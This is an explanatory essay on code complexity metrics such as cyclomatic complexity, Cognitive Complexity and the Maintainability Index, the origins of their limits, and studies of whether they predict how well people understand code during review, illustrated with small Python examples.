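# Code size, complexity metrics and the limits of human code review

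## What is counted when code is read and reviewed

People have to read source code, the text of a computer program, because someone will eventually have to correct it, extend it or fit new work to it. Reading takes up much of the job. *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2023) cites two field studies in which developers spent 58% and 70% of their time understanding code and only about 5% editing it.

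For about fifty years, software engineers have tried to keep code in portions that one person can understand. They limit the length of a function, the amount of branching inside it, and the number of changed lines that a colleague reviews at once. Many teams enforce limits with a tool that measures every function and flags those that exceed them. Each limit rests on a claim about how much a human reader can manage, and judging those claims requires knowing a few terms.

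### A function and a change to it

The lines below, in the language Python, work out what a library member owes for late books.

```
def total_fine(days_late_per_book):
    # 50 cents a day, after three free days
    total = 0

    for days in days_late_per_book:
        if days > 3:
            total = total + 0.50 * (days - 3)

    return total
```

This is a function, a named block of code that does one job and that other parts of the program can call. Java programmers call it a "method". Given a list of three books that are 2, 5 and 10 days late, it returns 4.50.

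Its length depends on how the lines are counted. An editor shows nine lines, but only six remain without the two blank lines and the comment (the line that starts with # and has no effect on the result). Those six are the source lines of code, or SLOC. In *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes (2022) counted length in three ways: without comments and blank lines, with them, and after a program had put all the code into one common layout, since programmers can spread the same code over different numbers of lines. They note that some earlier researchers never said which count they used.

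A decision point is a place where the program can go more than one way. The two here are the `for` line, which either takes the next book or stops, and the `if` line. A function's cyclomatic complexity, probably the most widely cited complexity metric, is its number of decision points plus one, so this function scores 3. Nesting depth is the number of loops and conditions around a line. The line that adds to the total is inside one of each, at depth 2, and a reader has to remember both to know when it runs. Cognitive Complexity, a newer metric, gives code a higher score for nesting.

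Now suppose the library caps the fine for each book at 10. A programmer edits the function and opens a pull request, a set of changes that others review before it joins the main program. Review tools show the old lines with a minus sign and the new ones with a plus.

```
         if days > 3:
-            total = total + 0.50 * (days - 3)
+            fine = 0.50 * (days - 3)
+            if fine > 10:
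+                total = 10
+            else:
+                total = total + fine
```

The change size is six lines in one file, and the change contains a defect. When a fine goes over the cap, the new code sets the total to 10 instead of adding 10 to it. The answer is right for one very late book, so a reviewer who tries one book in their head will approve the change. For two books, each 30 days late, the member owes 20 but the function returns 10. If the defect gets through review and somebody fixes it months later, it was a latent bug.

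*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) defines an error as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the specified results, and this case fits that definition. A reviewer might also ask the programmer to name the bare figure 10 so that the next person knows what it stands for. That would improve the code without correcting any result. After the change, the function has ten SLOC, three decision points and a maximum depth of 3, well within every limit in common use.

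### Four ways to measure understanding

Understandability is how easily people grasp a piece of code, and it cannot be measured directly. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) reviewed 95 experiments from 1979 to 2019 and found that the researchers shared no definition of it. In practice, each experimenter's choice of measure serves as the definition.

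*An Empirical Evaluation of the “Cognitive Complexity” Measure* (Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues, 2022) sorts measures of code understanding into four kinds. The first two are the time people take to answer a question about the code, such as what `total_fine` returns for a given list, and the share of answers they get right. The third is people's own ratings of how well they understood the code, typically on a scale of a few points. The fourth is physiological signals, such as eye movements or the brain's electrical activity, which researchers take as signs of effort.

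Response time and error rate can disagree, as an experiment described by Feitelson shows. Professional developers saw short loops and wrote down the values each would print. The standard loop, which counts from 0 up to but not including n, took them about 17 seconds, and around 10% got it wrong. Another version started at 1 and stopped one step earlier than usual. People who answered it correctly took about as long as before, but more than half of all answers were wrong. Feitelson's explanation is that many participants saw a familiar opening and answered for the loop they expected, so the error rate partly measures surprise. Loops that counted downwards did take longer, by about four seconds.

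Some researchers combine time and correctness into one score. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) includes a scheme that divides the correctness score by the time. Under this scheme, someone who gets 90% right at 30 seconds a question scores the same as someone who gets 60% right at 20 seconds, though no one would want to treat them as interchangeable reviewers.

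Ratings have the opposite weakness to a stopwatch because they capture how the code felt. The developers who misread the shifted loop would presumably have called it easy. Physiological signals don't depend on the reader's opinion. *NRevisit* (2025) counted how often a programmer's eyes returned to the same region of code and compared the count with mental load estimated from brain activity. The two rose together, with rank correlations of roughly 0.91 to 0.99, though the comparison covered only four programs. Both are signs of effort, however, and a person can work hard and still reach the wrong answer.

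Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, examined which measures of code comprehension are reliable. Five senior engineers ranked eight snippets by difficulty over three rounds, seeing anonymous summaries of each other's views between rounds. Then 44 students worked on the same snippets, and the researchers compared 14 measures of the students' performance with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the ranking best, and time generally matched it better than correctness did. The students' own ratings matched it weakly. Measures based on questions about the surface of the code, such as how many loops it has, showed no relation to the ranking or a negative one.

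The result rests on only eight snippets, and the standard it uses is itself a set of careful opinions. For code review in particular, error rates probably deserve more weight than they get here, because a reviewer who reads the library change quickly but misunderstands it will let the defect in.

### Experiments and repositories

Evidence about size and complexity comes from two sources with nearly opposite faults. One is controlled experiments, in which researchers give people code to work on and vary some feature of it. The loop experiment had 220 participants, who each saw 11 to 14 of its 40 snippets in random order. The loops differed only in where they started, where they stopped and which way they counted, so the researchers could attribute differences in performance to those details.

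Lavazza and colleagues reused the data of ten experiments, each with between 28 and 220 participants and between 6 and 126 code snippets. Six of the experiments used only students as participants. The snippets' average Cognitive Complexity was below 4 in seven experiments, and only two experiments included any snippet above 15, the usual limit for that metric. These experiments therefore offer very little direct evidence about code above that limit.

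Repository mining uses the stored history of a program, which includes its code, every past change and the programmer's message explaining each change. Chowdhury and colleagues extracted 785,606 methods from 49 open-source Java projects, then dropped trivial methods and any younger than two years, which left 520,874. For the first two years of each method's life, they counted the revisions and bug fixes and measured how much text changed. The study covers far more real code than a laboratory experiment could, but the researchers did not observe anyone reading it.

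Even the bug count is indirect. The researchers treated a change as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "error" or "flaw". A message like "Fix fines for members with several late books" would correctly add one bug to the count for `total_fine`, but "Fix typo in comment" would wrongly add one too. If no librarian noticed the missing money, nobody would fix the bug and it would not be counted. A long function may also attract edits because it deals with a difficult problem, in which case splitting it up might not help. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend keeping methods to 24 lines. Justifying that limit takes evidence that longer methods need more work and some reason to think that length is the cause.

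### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal review began with the inspection meetings that Fagan described at IBM in 1976. An inspection ideally involved four people: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it and a tester. After an overview and individual preparation, they met, and one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the code aloud, covering every branch at least once. When someone spotted an error, the moderator noted it and the reading continued. The group was not allowed to look for solutions during the meeting. The coder repaired the errors afterwards, and the moderator checked that every repair was made. In one systems-programming case, inspections of design and code caught about two thirds of all the errors found during development.

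Formal inspections took a lot of time, and the participants had to find an hour when they could all meet. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe the kind of review that has largely replaced them as informal, regular and dependent on software tools. A developer opens a pull request, one or more reviewers read it when it suits them and comment on particular lines, and the developer revises it until the reviewers accept or reject it.

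Finding defects is the main reason people give for reviewing code. Of 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey in 2012, 44% ranked it first. But in a sample of 570 review comments, 78 (14%) concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, while 165 (29%) proposed improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. Programmers also valued review as a way to learn unfamiliar parts of a system and to keep the team aware of changes. The number of comments is a poor measure of their value, since one serious defect can matter more than fifty remarks about naming. Still, judging a review only by the defects it found leaves out part of what the reviewers were doing.

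### The usual limits

Limits on code length are older than any complexity metric in use today. In *A Complexity Measure* (1976), McCabe mentions a 50-line limit at IBM and a two-page limit at TRW, an American engineering company. He thought these limits were inadequate because a short program can still have many branches, and he proposed a cyclomatic complexity limit of 10, which he called "a reasonable, but not magical, upper limit".

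The limit for Cognitive Complexity is based on McCabe's. SonarSource's code-checking tools use rule *S3776* to flag functions that score above 15. When a user on the company's forum asked why the limit was 15, an employee replied that there was no scientific formula. The company had started with McCabe's 10, found that it flagged too much in open-source projects, and raised it until the results looked right. The same process led to a limit of 25 for C and C++, which is also the default in LLVM's free *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check.

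The best-known limit on code review comes from a 2006 study of reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review software and had Cisco as a customer. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, is SmartBear's own summary of the study.

| Quantity | Limit | Who proposed it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function length | 50 lines; two pages | IBM; TRW | Company practice |
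| Function length | 24 SLOC | Chowdhury and colleagues | Repository mining |
| Cyclomatic complexity of a function | 10 | McCabe | Experience on his own projects |
| Cognitive Complexity of a function | 15 (25 for C and C++) | SonarSource | Trial runs on open-source code |
| Lines in one review | 200 to 400 | SmartBear | Review records at Cisco |
| Length of one session | Two hours | Fagan | Inspection teams tiring at IBM |

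Programmers disagree widely about how long a method should be. Chowdhury and colleagues quote an online discussion in which suggestions ranged from 5–15 lines to 100–200 lines.

### Three kinds of size budget

Any such cap is a size budget, an upper limit on what a team asks one person to check. It may be measured in lines, branches, files or minutes. A budget per unit of code, such as the limits on length and complexity, applies to a single function regardless of how much code surrounds it. A budget per sitting limits what a reviewer takes on at one time, such as 400 lines or two hours. A budget per reviewer per week limits the total one person reviews in that week.

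A team can keep to one of these limits and break another. A 2,000-line change made up of a hundred 20-line functions meets the 24-line rule, but it is five times the largest review that SmartBear recommends. If the author splits it into ten pull requests of 200 lines, each one is within SmartBear's recommendation, but the reviewers still have 2,000 lines to read that week.

None of the limits in the table is weekly. The closest is Fagan's view that two two-hour sessions a day are acceptable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company who had recently commented on code there. The median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours of review a week. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan planned for inspecting systems code, excluding preparation, a reviewer could cover 900 to 1,500 lines in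 that time. At 400 lines an hour, which AgileConnection gives as close to the fastest sensible pace, a reviewer could cover 2,400 to 4,000.

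## How complexity metrics turn code into a number

A tool must reduce a function to a single number before it can apply a limit such as 10 or 15. Common metrics count branches, symbols, lines or levels of nesting, or combine several of these counts in a formula. Two small functions show how much the choice of metric matters. Each handles a library's closing-time jobs and contains one condition and two loops.

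```
def close_nested(is_open, loans):
    if is_open:
        lock_doors()
        for loan in loans:
            send_reminder(loan)
            while book_waiting():
                shelve_book()

def close_in_order(is_open, loans):
    if is_open:
        lock_doors()
    for loan in loans:
        send_reminder(loan)
    while book_waiting():
        shelve_book()
```

The two versions differ only in function name and indentation, but Python uses indentation to show which lines belong inside which, so they behave differently. `close_nested` sends reminders only if the library is open, and it looks for returned books after each reminder. `close_in_order` sends the reminders and shelves the books whether or not the library is open.

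### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe started from a diagram of the function. Each stretch of code that runs straight through becomes a node, and each possible step from one stretch to another becomes an edge. For a single function, cyclomatic complexity is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus 2. `close_in_order` has seven nodes (three tests, three actions and the end) and nine edges, so it scores 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. `close_nested` has the same number of nodes and edges, connected differently, so it also scores 4.

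Cyclomatic complexity is the size of the smallest set of paths that can be combined to produce every other path through a function. McCabe considered counting all the paths, but a loop can make their number infinite, and even without loops it can grow very fast. He imagined a 50-line program made of 25 IF statements in a row, which could have about 33.5 million paths but has a cyclomatic complexity of 26. If the same 25 conditions were nested inside one another, there would be 26 paths, and the score would still be 26.

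McCabe also proved that the number of decision points plus one gives the same answer, so nobody needs to draw the diagram. He counted a test of the form "A and B" as two decisions, since a programmer could write it as one IF inside another, and a choice among N cases as N − 1. Lines that don't branch aren't counted, so adding a hundred assignments to a function doesn't change its score. The score was partly a guide to testing, as it gives the minimum number of independent paths that a tester should try.

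### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Halstead's metrics, which date from 1977, treat a program as a string of operators, such as `+` or `if`, and the operands they act on, such as names and numbers. A program with N symbols in total and η different ones has a volume of N·log2(η). Picking one symbol out of η takes log2(η) yes-or-no answers, or bits, so the volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program down.

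For the closing routines, suppose that keywords and the brackets of a function call are operators, that names are operands, and that the header line doesn't count. Each body then has seven operators of four kinds and eight operands of seven kinds, so N = 15, η = 11, and each function's volume is 15 × log2(11), or about 51.9. One could equally count a called function's name and its brackets as one operator. Each body then has 11 symbols of 10 kinds, and the volume drops to 36.5. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) point out in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* that nobody has settled what an operator or an operand is in languages such as Java, so two tools can give different results for the same code.

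The Maintainability Index combines volume with two other counts:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 (cyclomatic complexity) − 16.2 ln(lines)

A higher value is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Both closing routines have seven SLOC, so both get 171 − 20.54 − 0.92 − 31.52, or about 118. Microsoft's Visual Studio rescales the result to a range of 0 to 100, which gives 69.

In *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, van Deursen (2014) traces the constants to a 1992 study by Oman and Hagemeister. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard rated the maintainability of several of the company's C and Pascal systems on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers calculated 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best matched the ratings. Tool makers then used the constants for other languages without refitting them.

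Length has the largest effect on the index. Doubling the number of lines lowers it by 11.2 points, as much as adding 49 decision points. The index also averages over all the functions in a system. As Heitlager and colleagues note, most functions in a typical object-oriented program are trivial, so average complexity stays low even when a few functions are very complex. A programmer also can't tell from a low index what to change.

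An optional term, 50 sin√(2.46 × comments), raises the score for commented code. It gives sensible results only if the share of comment lines is entered as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the share is entered as a percentage, 1% adds about 50 points and 9% subtracts about 50.

### Nesting depth and Cognitive Complexity

Maximum nesting depth is the first of these metrics to give the two closing routines different scores. The call to `shelve_book` is inside three control structures in `close_nested` and one in `close_in_order`, so the depths are 3 and 1. The metric is crude, because one deeply nested line counts as much as fifty at the same depth.

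Cognitive Complexity combines nesting with a count of branches. In SonarSource's white paper, Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, accepts that McCabe's number is good for planning tests but argues that it misjudges how hard code is to understand. The main rules are these:

| Code | Points |
|---|---|
| `if`, a loop, `switch` (a choice among listed values), `catch` (code that handles an error) | 1, plus 1 for each level of nesting around it |
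| `else` or `else if` | 1 |
| Each run of the same logical operator, such as "a and b and c" | 1 |
| A function that calls itself, or a jump to a labelled line | 1 |
| The function itself, `try`, an early `return` | 0 |

An `else` gets no extra points for nesting because, in Campbell's view, the reader has already made that mental effort at the `if`. Code inside the `else` still counts as one level deeper. A `switch` gets one point however many cases it has, because a reader can often take it in at a glance.

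In `close_nested`, the `if` scores 1, the `for` 2 and the `while` 3, for a total of 6. In `close_in_order`, each scores 1, for a total of 3. Lavazza and colleagues use the same three structures to show the difference. The gap grows quickly with depth, because n nested structures score n(n + 1)/2. Five nested structures score 15, the most SonarSource's default rule allows, and six score 21, compared with 6 for six in a row.

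Logical operators and nesting affect the two complexity scores differently. An `if` that tests "a and b and c or d or e and f" adds 4 to Cognitive Complexity, one for the `if` and one for each of the three runs of like operators. It adds 6 to McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, which counts each of the six conditions. In the library fines example, adding the cap raised cyclomatic complexity from 3 to 4 but Cognitive Complexity from 3 to 7, because the new `if` is nested two levels deep and has an `else`.

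For comparison with real code, the last column below gives medians for 28 Java methods that students were asked to debug in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2025).

| Metric | `close_nested` | `close_in_order` | Median Java method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOC | 7 | 7 | 31 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Halstead volume | 51.9 | 51.9 | 839 |
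| Maintainability Index (171-point scale) | 118 | 118 | 77 |
| Maximum nesting depth | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cognitive Complexity | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The closing routines are an extreme case, built to differ only in nesting. In ordinary code the metrics mostly rise and fall together. Lavazza (2022), in *An Extended Study of the Correlation of Cognitive Complexity-related Code Measures*, analysed 3,610 methods from nine open-source Java projects, excluding those with Cognitive Complexity below 5 or above 50. The rank correlation between Cognitive Complexity and cyclomatic complexity was 0.85. A formula using only cyclomatic complexity, nesting and lines predicted Cognitive Complexity with an average error of 1.77 points, against an average score of 12, so Cognitive Complexity would add little for a team that already tracks those three measures.

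### What the numbers leave out

Renaming `lock_doors` to `f1` and `loans` to `x` would not change any score in the table. Neither would swapping the names `lock_doors` and `shelve_book`, though that would mislead readers. Comments affect only the optional term of the Maintainability Index, which depends on the number of comments and not their content. In their consulting work, Heitlager and colleagues found no relation between the number of comment lines and maintainability. Many of the comments they saw were old, commented-out code.

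The metrics also don't measure how difficult the subject is. A function that works out a drug dose from a single formula has no branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 1 and its Cognitive Complexity is 0, but checking it takes some knowledge of pharmacology. The metrics don't measure whether code is correct, either. Fixing the defect in the library's fines leaves the cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity unchanged, but adds two symbols, which makes the Maintainability Index slightly worse.

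The omission with the largest practical effect is the complexity inside called functions. The closing routine gets the same score whether `book_waiting()` compares two numbers or runs a long search with forty branches. Cognitive Complexity leaves this out deliberately. Campbell argues that a well-named function lets a reader take in several statements as one, so the metric should not discourage programmers from writing such functions.

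### Splitting a function

Because a call adds nothing to a function's score, a programmer can lower the score by moving part of the code into another function. Here is `close_nested` again, split into three pieces.

```
def close_nested(is_open, loans):
    if is_open:
        lock_doors()
        remind_all(loans)

def remind_all(loans):
    for loan in loans:
        send_reminder(loan)
        shelve_all()

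def shelve_all():
    while book_waiting():
        shelve_book()
```

The program does what it did before. No function now scores more than 1 for Cognitive Complexity, and the total has fallen from 6 to 3 because the loops no longer get extra points for the structures around them. Total cyclomatic complexity has risen from 4 to 6, since every function starts at 1. To work out when `shelve_book` runs, a reader still has to combine the same condition and two loops, which are now in three different places.

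*McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018), a post on the Shape of Code blog, shows how splitting a function can lower its score without reducing the number of paths. A function with four `if`/`else` statements in a row scores 5 and has 16 possible paths. Moving each statement into its own function leaves a main function that scores 1 and four others that score 2 each, but there are still 16 paths. The post compares this to accounting fraud, which is too harsh as a general verdict because a reader who trusts the names of the four functions may never need to open them. McCabe's own rule for a group of functions was to add up their scores, so the total rises from 5 to 9 after the split, but complexity limits apply to each function separately.

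A developer on SonarSource's forum described a C# function for cleaning up text that scored 19. Rewriting it with helper functions defined inside the main one lowered the score only to 17. Moving the helpers outside lowered the main function's score to 5 by the developer's count, or 6 under the white paper's rules. The developer considered the last two versions equally easy to read. SonarSource's staff agreed that the tool should score inner functions separately, which would lower the 17 without any change to the code.

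Software can also split methods this way. *Automatizing Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction* describes a tool that finds pieces of a method to move into new methods. In ten open-source projects, it resolved 78% of 1,050 warnings about methods scoring above 15. The tool moved code without simplifying the logic, so a score that drops below the limit is weak evidence that the code has become easier to follow.

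### Where 10 and 15 came from

McCabe's limit of 10 was a working rule for programmers on his projects. They calculated each module's complexity as they wrote it and had to split or redo any module above 10. He wanted modules to be manageable and testers to be able to cover their independent paths. He allowed one exception, for modules with a long list of separate cases.

The closest thing to evidence for a limit of 10 in his paper is a tape of 24 Fortran subroutines from a real-time graphics system. Ten of them scored between 16 and 64. When he asked the project's members about this, they said they had chosen the subroutines because they were troublesome. He found "a close correlation" between the ranking by complexity and their ranking by reliability, but gives no figure for it. The tape had no trouble-free subroutines for comparison, and he doesn't check whether a ranking by length would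 have matched the reliability ranking as closely. Even a perfect match would not show that the limit should be 10 rather than 7 or 14.

SonarSource initially applied the cyclomatic complexity limit of 10 to Cognitive Complexity, which has a different scale. Code with a cyclomatic complexity of 10 has nine decision points, which give a Cognitive Complexity of 9 if they follow one another and 45 if each is nested inside the previous one. In the forum thread *How to use Cognitive Complexity?*, Gerald asked whether the eventual limit of 15 was based on field data. Campbell later described the method as "observations + gut feel" and said that the staff had kept no records to publish.

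Trial runs on existing projects show how much code would exceed a limit, not how much complexity a reader can manage. The higher limit for C and C++ has the same weakness, since it reflects the greater tolerance for this kind of complexity that Campbell saw in existing C projects. A function scoring 20 therefore passes in C and fails in Java, though nobody has shown that C programmers can keep track of more. Gerald also wanted to know how much Cognitive Complexity a whole team could handle, but Campbell had no data on that.

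Defaults spread regardless of how their authors chose them. Biome, another code-checking tool, also uses 15 as the default in its *noExcessiveCognitiveComplexity* rule. NASA also has a limit of 15, but for cyclomatic complexity, and asks for a documented justification when a safety-critical component exceeds it.

### SonarSource's acceptance test

In 2018 Campbell published a small evaluation of whether developers accepted or rejected Cognitive Complexity in open-source projects that used SonarCloud, the company's online checking service. Lavazza and colleagues report that it covered 22 projects, that fixing the flagged code counted as acceptance, and that about 77% of developers accepted the metric. That figure is probably the share of projects, not developers, because Campbell judged acceptance project by project and 17 of 22 is 77%.

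The result shows that most of these teams thought the warnings worth acting on, which matters because programmers soon ignore a tool that flags harmless code. But a team may fix a warning just to make it go away, which can be easy, as the splitting examples show. The projects had also chosen to use SonarSource's service, so their developers were probably more receptive to its warnings than most.

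Campbell's test had no comparison group. If the tool had flagged the longest functions instead, or those with the highest cyclomatic complexity, the teams might have fixed just as many. The test also couldn't detect functions that are hard to understand but score low, because the tool never flagged them. Nobody timed or questioned readers before and after a fix, so the 77% shows how developers responded to warnings but not whether the code became easier to understand.

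## Whether complexity metrics predict how hard code is to understand

Researchers test whether a metric reflects how hard code is to understand by giving people code, measuring how well they understand it and checking whether the results follow the metric. They usually summarize the relationship as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. If reading time and a metric's score had a correlation of 1, higher-scoring code would always take longer to read. At 0, the score would not help predict the time. By a common convention, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

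### A test of 121 measures

The broadest test, *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, tried 121 measures and had a discouraging result. Of these measures, 105 came from the code, 11 came from its documentation, and five described the developer, including years of Java experience. The 121 included length, nesting and cyclomatic complexity, but not Cognitive Complexity.

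The study used 50 methods of 30 to 70 lines each from ten Java systems, chosen by an algorithm to be as unlike one another as possible. The readers were 38 bachelor's students, 12 master's and doctoral students and 13 professional developers. Each received up to eight methods and could look up the code that a method called or search the web. Readers clicked a button to say whether they had understood the method. If they said yes, the method disappeared and they answered three questions: what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used some outside component. This produced 444 evaluations, about nine for each method.

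The researchers dropped measures that nearly duplicated others, which left 73, and 51 of those had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any outcome. The strongest correlations were about 0.16 in size, and one of them was the opposite of what would be expected, since people answered fewer questions correctly about methods with a more coherent vocabulary. Combining measures helped a little. The best model's predictions of correctness had a correlation of 0.37 with the real results, but they were typically off by about one question in three. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes, while the average reading took less than two and a half minutes.

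The choice of questions probably explains part of this. None of the three questions was about what the method returns for a given input or when a particular line runs, which extra branches should make harder to work out. A reader could follow every branch and still not know what an abbreviation stands for. The experiment is therefore better evidence that metrics don't account for a reader's knowledge of the subject and its libraries than that branching makes no difference.

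The study also found that readers' claims to understand code were often unreliable, which matters for code review. Readers said they had understood the method in about 69% of evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said so but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so nearly three in ten claims of understanding failed a simple check. Scalabrino and colleagues later interviewed five developers about the method that had misled people most. Three said they understood it, but when asked to describe what it did, one of them realised that he didn't know why it contained a loop.

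### Ten experiments pooled

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested Cognitive Complexity, which Scalabrino and colleagues had left out. They looked for earlier experiments in which people had tried to understand code, and found 56 relevant papers by screening 7,068 search results and checking reference lists. They could get both the code and the results for ten experiments, which gave them 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. None of the original researchers had set out to test Cognitive Complexity.

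For each experiment, they averaged the readers' results for each snippet and correlated those averages with the snippets' Cognitive Complexity scores. They then pooled the correlations with a method that allows the true relationship to differ between experiments. If Cognitive Complexity measures how hard code is to understand, higher scores should go with longer times, greater combined difficulty, fewer correct answers and lower ratings for ease. The brain measurement should also fall, for reasons explained below.

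| Measure | Experiments | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer over code that scored higher for complexity and found it harder, but they made hardly any more mistakes. The results for correctness varied widely, and in at least one experiment people did considerably better on higher-scoring code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by spending more time. That's plausible in an experiment, where people have little else to do, but a reviewer with several pull requests waiting may not spend the extra time and could then miss more defects.

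A correlation of 0.54 with time seems to conflict with the result from Scalabrino and colleagues, whose data are among the ten sets. Much of the difference probably arises because Muñoz Barón and colleagues used average times, while Scalabrino and colleagues used separate readings. Suppose three methods score 4, 8 and 12. Ann reads them in 1, 2 and 3 minutes, and Ben, who is new to the language, takes 6, 7 and 8. Their average times are 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 minutes, which rise in a straight line with the scores, so the correlation is 1. Across the six separate readings it is only 0.31, because most of the variation in time is between Ann and Ben.

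The two teams also reported different kinds of correlation. Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of pairs and usually gives smaller values. On that scale, 0.54 would be about 0.36.

Both results can therefore be right. The pooled figure describes how well the metric ranks code for an average reader, which is what a team needs to set a limit for everybody. The weaker figures describe how well a metric predicts one person's understanding of one method, which is closer to the question of whether a reviewer has understood a particular change.

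### Cognitive Complexity against older metrics

Cognitive Complexity is related to reading time, but that does not show that it works better than counting lines. Lavazza and colleagues also measured the code in the same ten datasets with older metrics: lines, cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and, where their tool supported the language, the Halstead measures and the Maintainability Index. For each metric, they fitted a model to all the snippets but one, predicted how people had done on the one left out, and repeated this for every snippet.

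Some experiments timed more than one task, so there were 13 comparisons of how well the metrics predicted time. Cognitive Complexity had the smallest average error in six of them, but in five of those six, its lead over at least one older metric was negligible. In the sixth, it clearly beat every other available metric. For people's ratings, the difference between Cognitive Complexity and an older metric was negligible in 31 of 36 comparisons. Models that combined several metrics predicted about equally well with or without Cognitive Complexity.

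These comparisons can't show whether Cognitive Complexity's extra points for nesting help with the deeply nested functions that the rule is meant to catch, because most of the snippets had little nesting. Across all ten datasets, the median snippet length was nine lines, the median nesting depth was 1, and the median Cognitive Complexity was 2, far below the limit of 15. The short closing routine in the previous section has no nesting and scored 3, higher than most of this code. Cognitive Complexity differs from a plain count of branches mainly when structures are nested, so the two measures had little room to differ on most of these snippets.

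Lenarduzzi, Kilamo and Janes (2023) tested larger pieces of code in *Does Cyclomatic or Cognitive Complexity Better Represents Code Understandability?* They asked 216 junior developers, all final-year students who had worked as developers for at least a year, to rate how easy 12 Java classes (bundles of related methods and data) were to understand. Cognitive Complexity predicted the ratings slightly better than cyclomatic complexity, but the researchers judged neither to be a good predictor.

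Twelve classes are too few to separate two similar metrics, especially when they also differed in other ways, such as duplicated code. One class had a cyclomatic complexity of 110 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0. That can happen when a class has many methods without branches, because each method adds 1 to cyclomatic complexity and nothing to Cognitive Complexity. Cyclomatic complexity mostly counts methods in such a class, so the comparison was partly between the number of methods and the amount of branching.

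### Debugging methods of ordinary size

Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) used code much closer to the limits in *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*. They chose 32 methods from two open-source Java libraries for processing JSON, a common text format for data. The methods had a median Cognitive Complexity of 12 and a maximum of 43. Each contained a real defect that the project had since fixed, and came with tests that would show whether a repair worked.

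Three master's students each worked on 16 methods over two four-hour sessions. They had no time limit on a task and eventually repaired every method, so the researchers measured understanding by the time taken. The repairs were trivial once a student had found the fault, and the students spent most of their time reading. A task took 28 minutes on average, with a range from 9 to 77.

Models based on a single metric predicted these times with an average error of 27% to 32% of the mean. Cyclomatic complexity had the lowest error, at 26.9%, and Cognitive Complexity had an error of 31.3%. Adding a second, third or fourth metric did not reduce the error.

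The repair times had a standard deviation of 11.8 minutes. If they followed a bell curve, someone who ignored the code and always guessed 28 minutes would be wrong by about 9.4 minutes on average, or a third, compared with 7.6 to 9.0 minutes for the models. That simple guess would probably do somewhat better than the bell curve suggests, because the real times included one extreme value of 77 minutes. So the metrics seem to have carried some information about how long a repair would take, but not much.

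A later study did not reproduce this result. In April 2024, Kapitsaki and colleagues gave 28 of the methods to seven bachelor's students in Cyprus, who each had eight tasks in a single four-hour session. Not every student completed every repair. The researchers found no correlation between any of the metrics and either repair time or failed repairs. Their two best models, each using two metrics, had errors of 42% and 48%, counting only successful repairs.

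The students' results differed widely even on the same code. When several students repaired the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest, and for one method the times were 7 and 20 minutes. On eight methods, at least one student failed and another succeeded. Kapitsaki and colleagues concluded that the students' skills mattered much more than the features of the code. The three students in the earlier experiment had similar training and nearly equal average times, which may have made the smaller effect of the code easier to detect.

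Three people are too few to show how much readers usually differ, and the researchers had picked them because they were alike. With 28 methods, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value between about −0.37 and 0.37, so the second experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Besides the students' skills, the two experiments differed in how the times were collected. In the first, the researchers took them from the students' uploads to a code repository, while in the second the students reported their own. Kapitsaki and colleagues also didn't test the students' skill beforehand, but inferred it from the same performances it was supposed to explain.

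### How much depends on the reader

Data from Scalabrino and colleagues, who studied more people, support the same conclusion. The standard deviation of reading time was about 185 seconds between people reading the same method and 162 seconds between methods read by the same person. For correct answers, the two standard deviations were almost the same. Kapitsaki and colleagues reanalysed these data and again found wide differences between readers and hardly any relationship with the metrics.

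Developers interviewed by Scalabrino and colleagues gave an example of why such differences arise. One method set up support for a particular dialect of SQL, the language for querying databases. Four of the five developers understood it in about two minutes, while the fifth, who had no experience of SQL dialects, took five minutes. A metric would give the method the same score regardless of who reads it.

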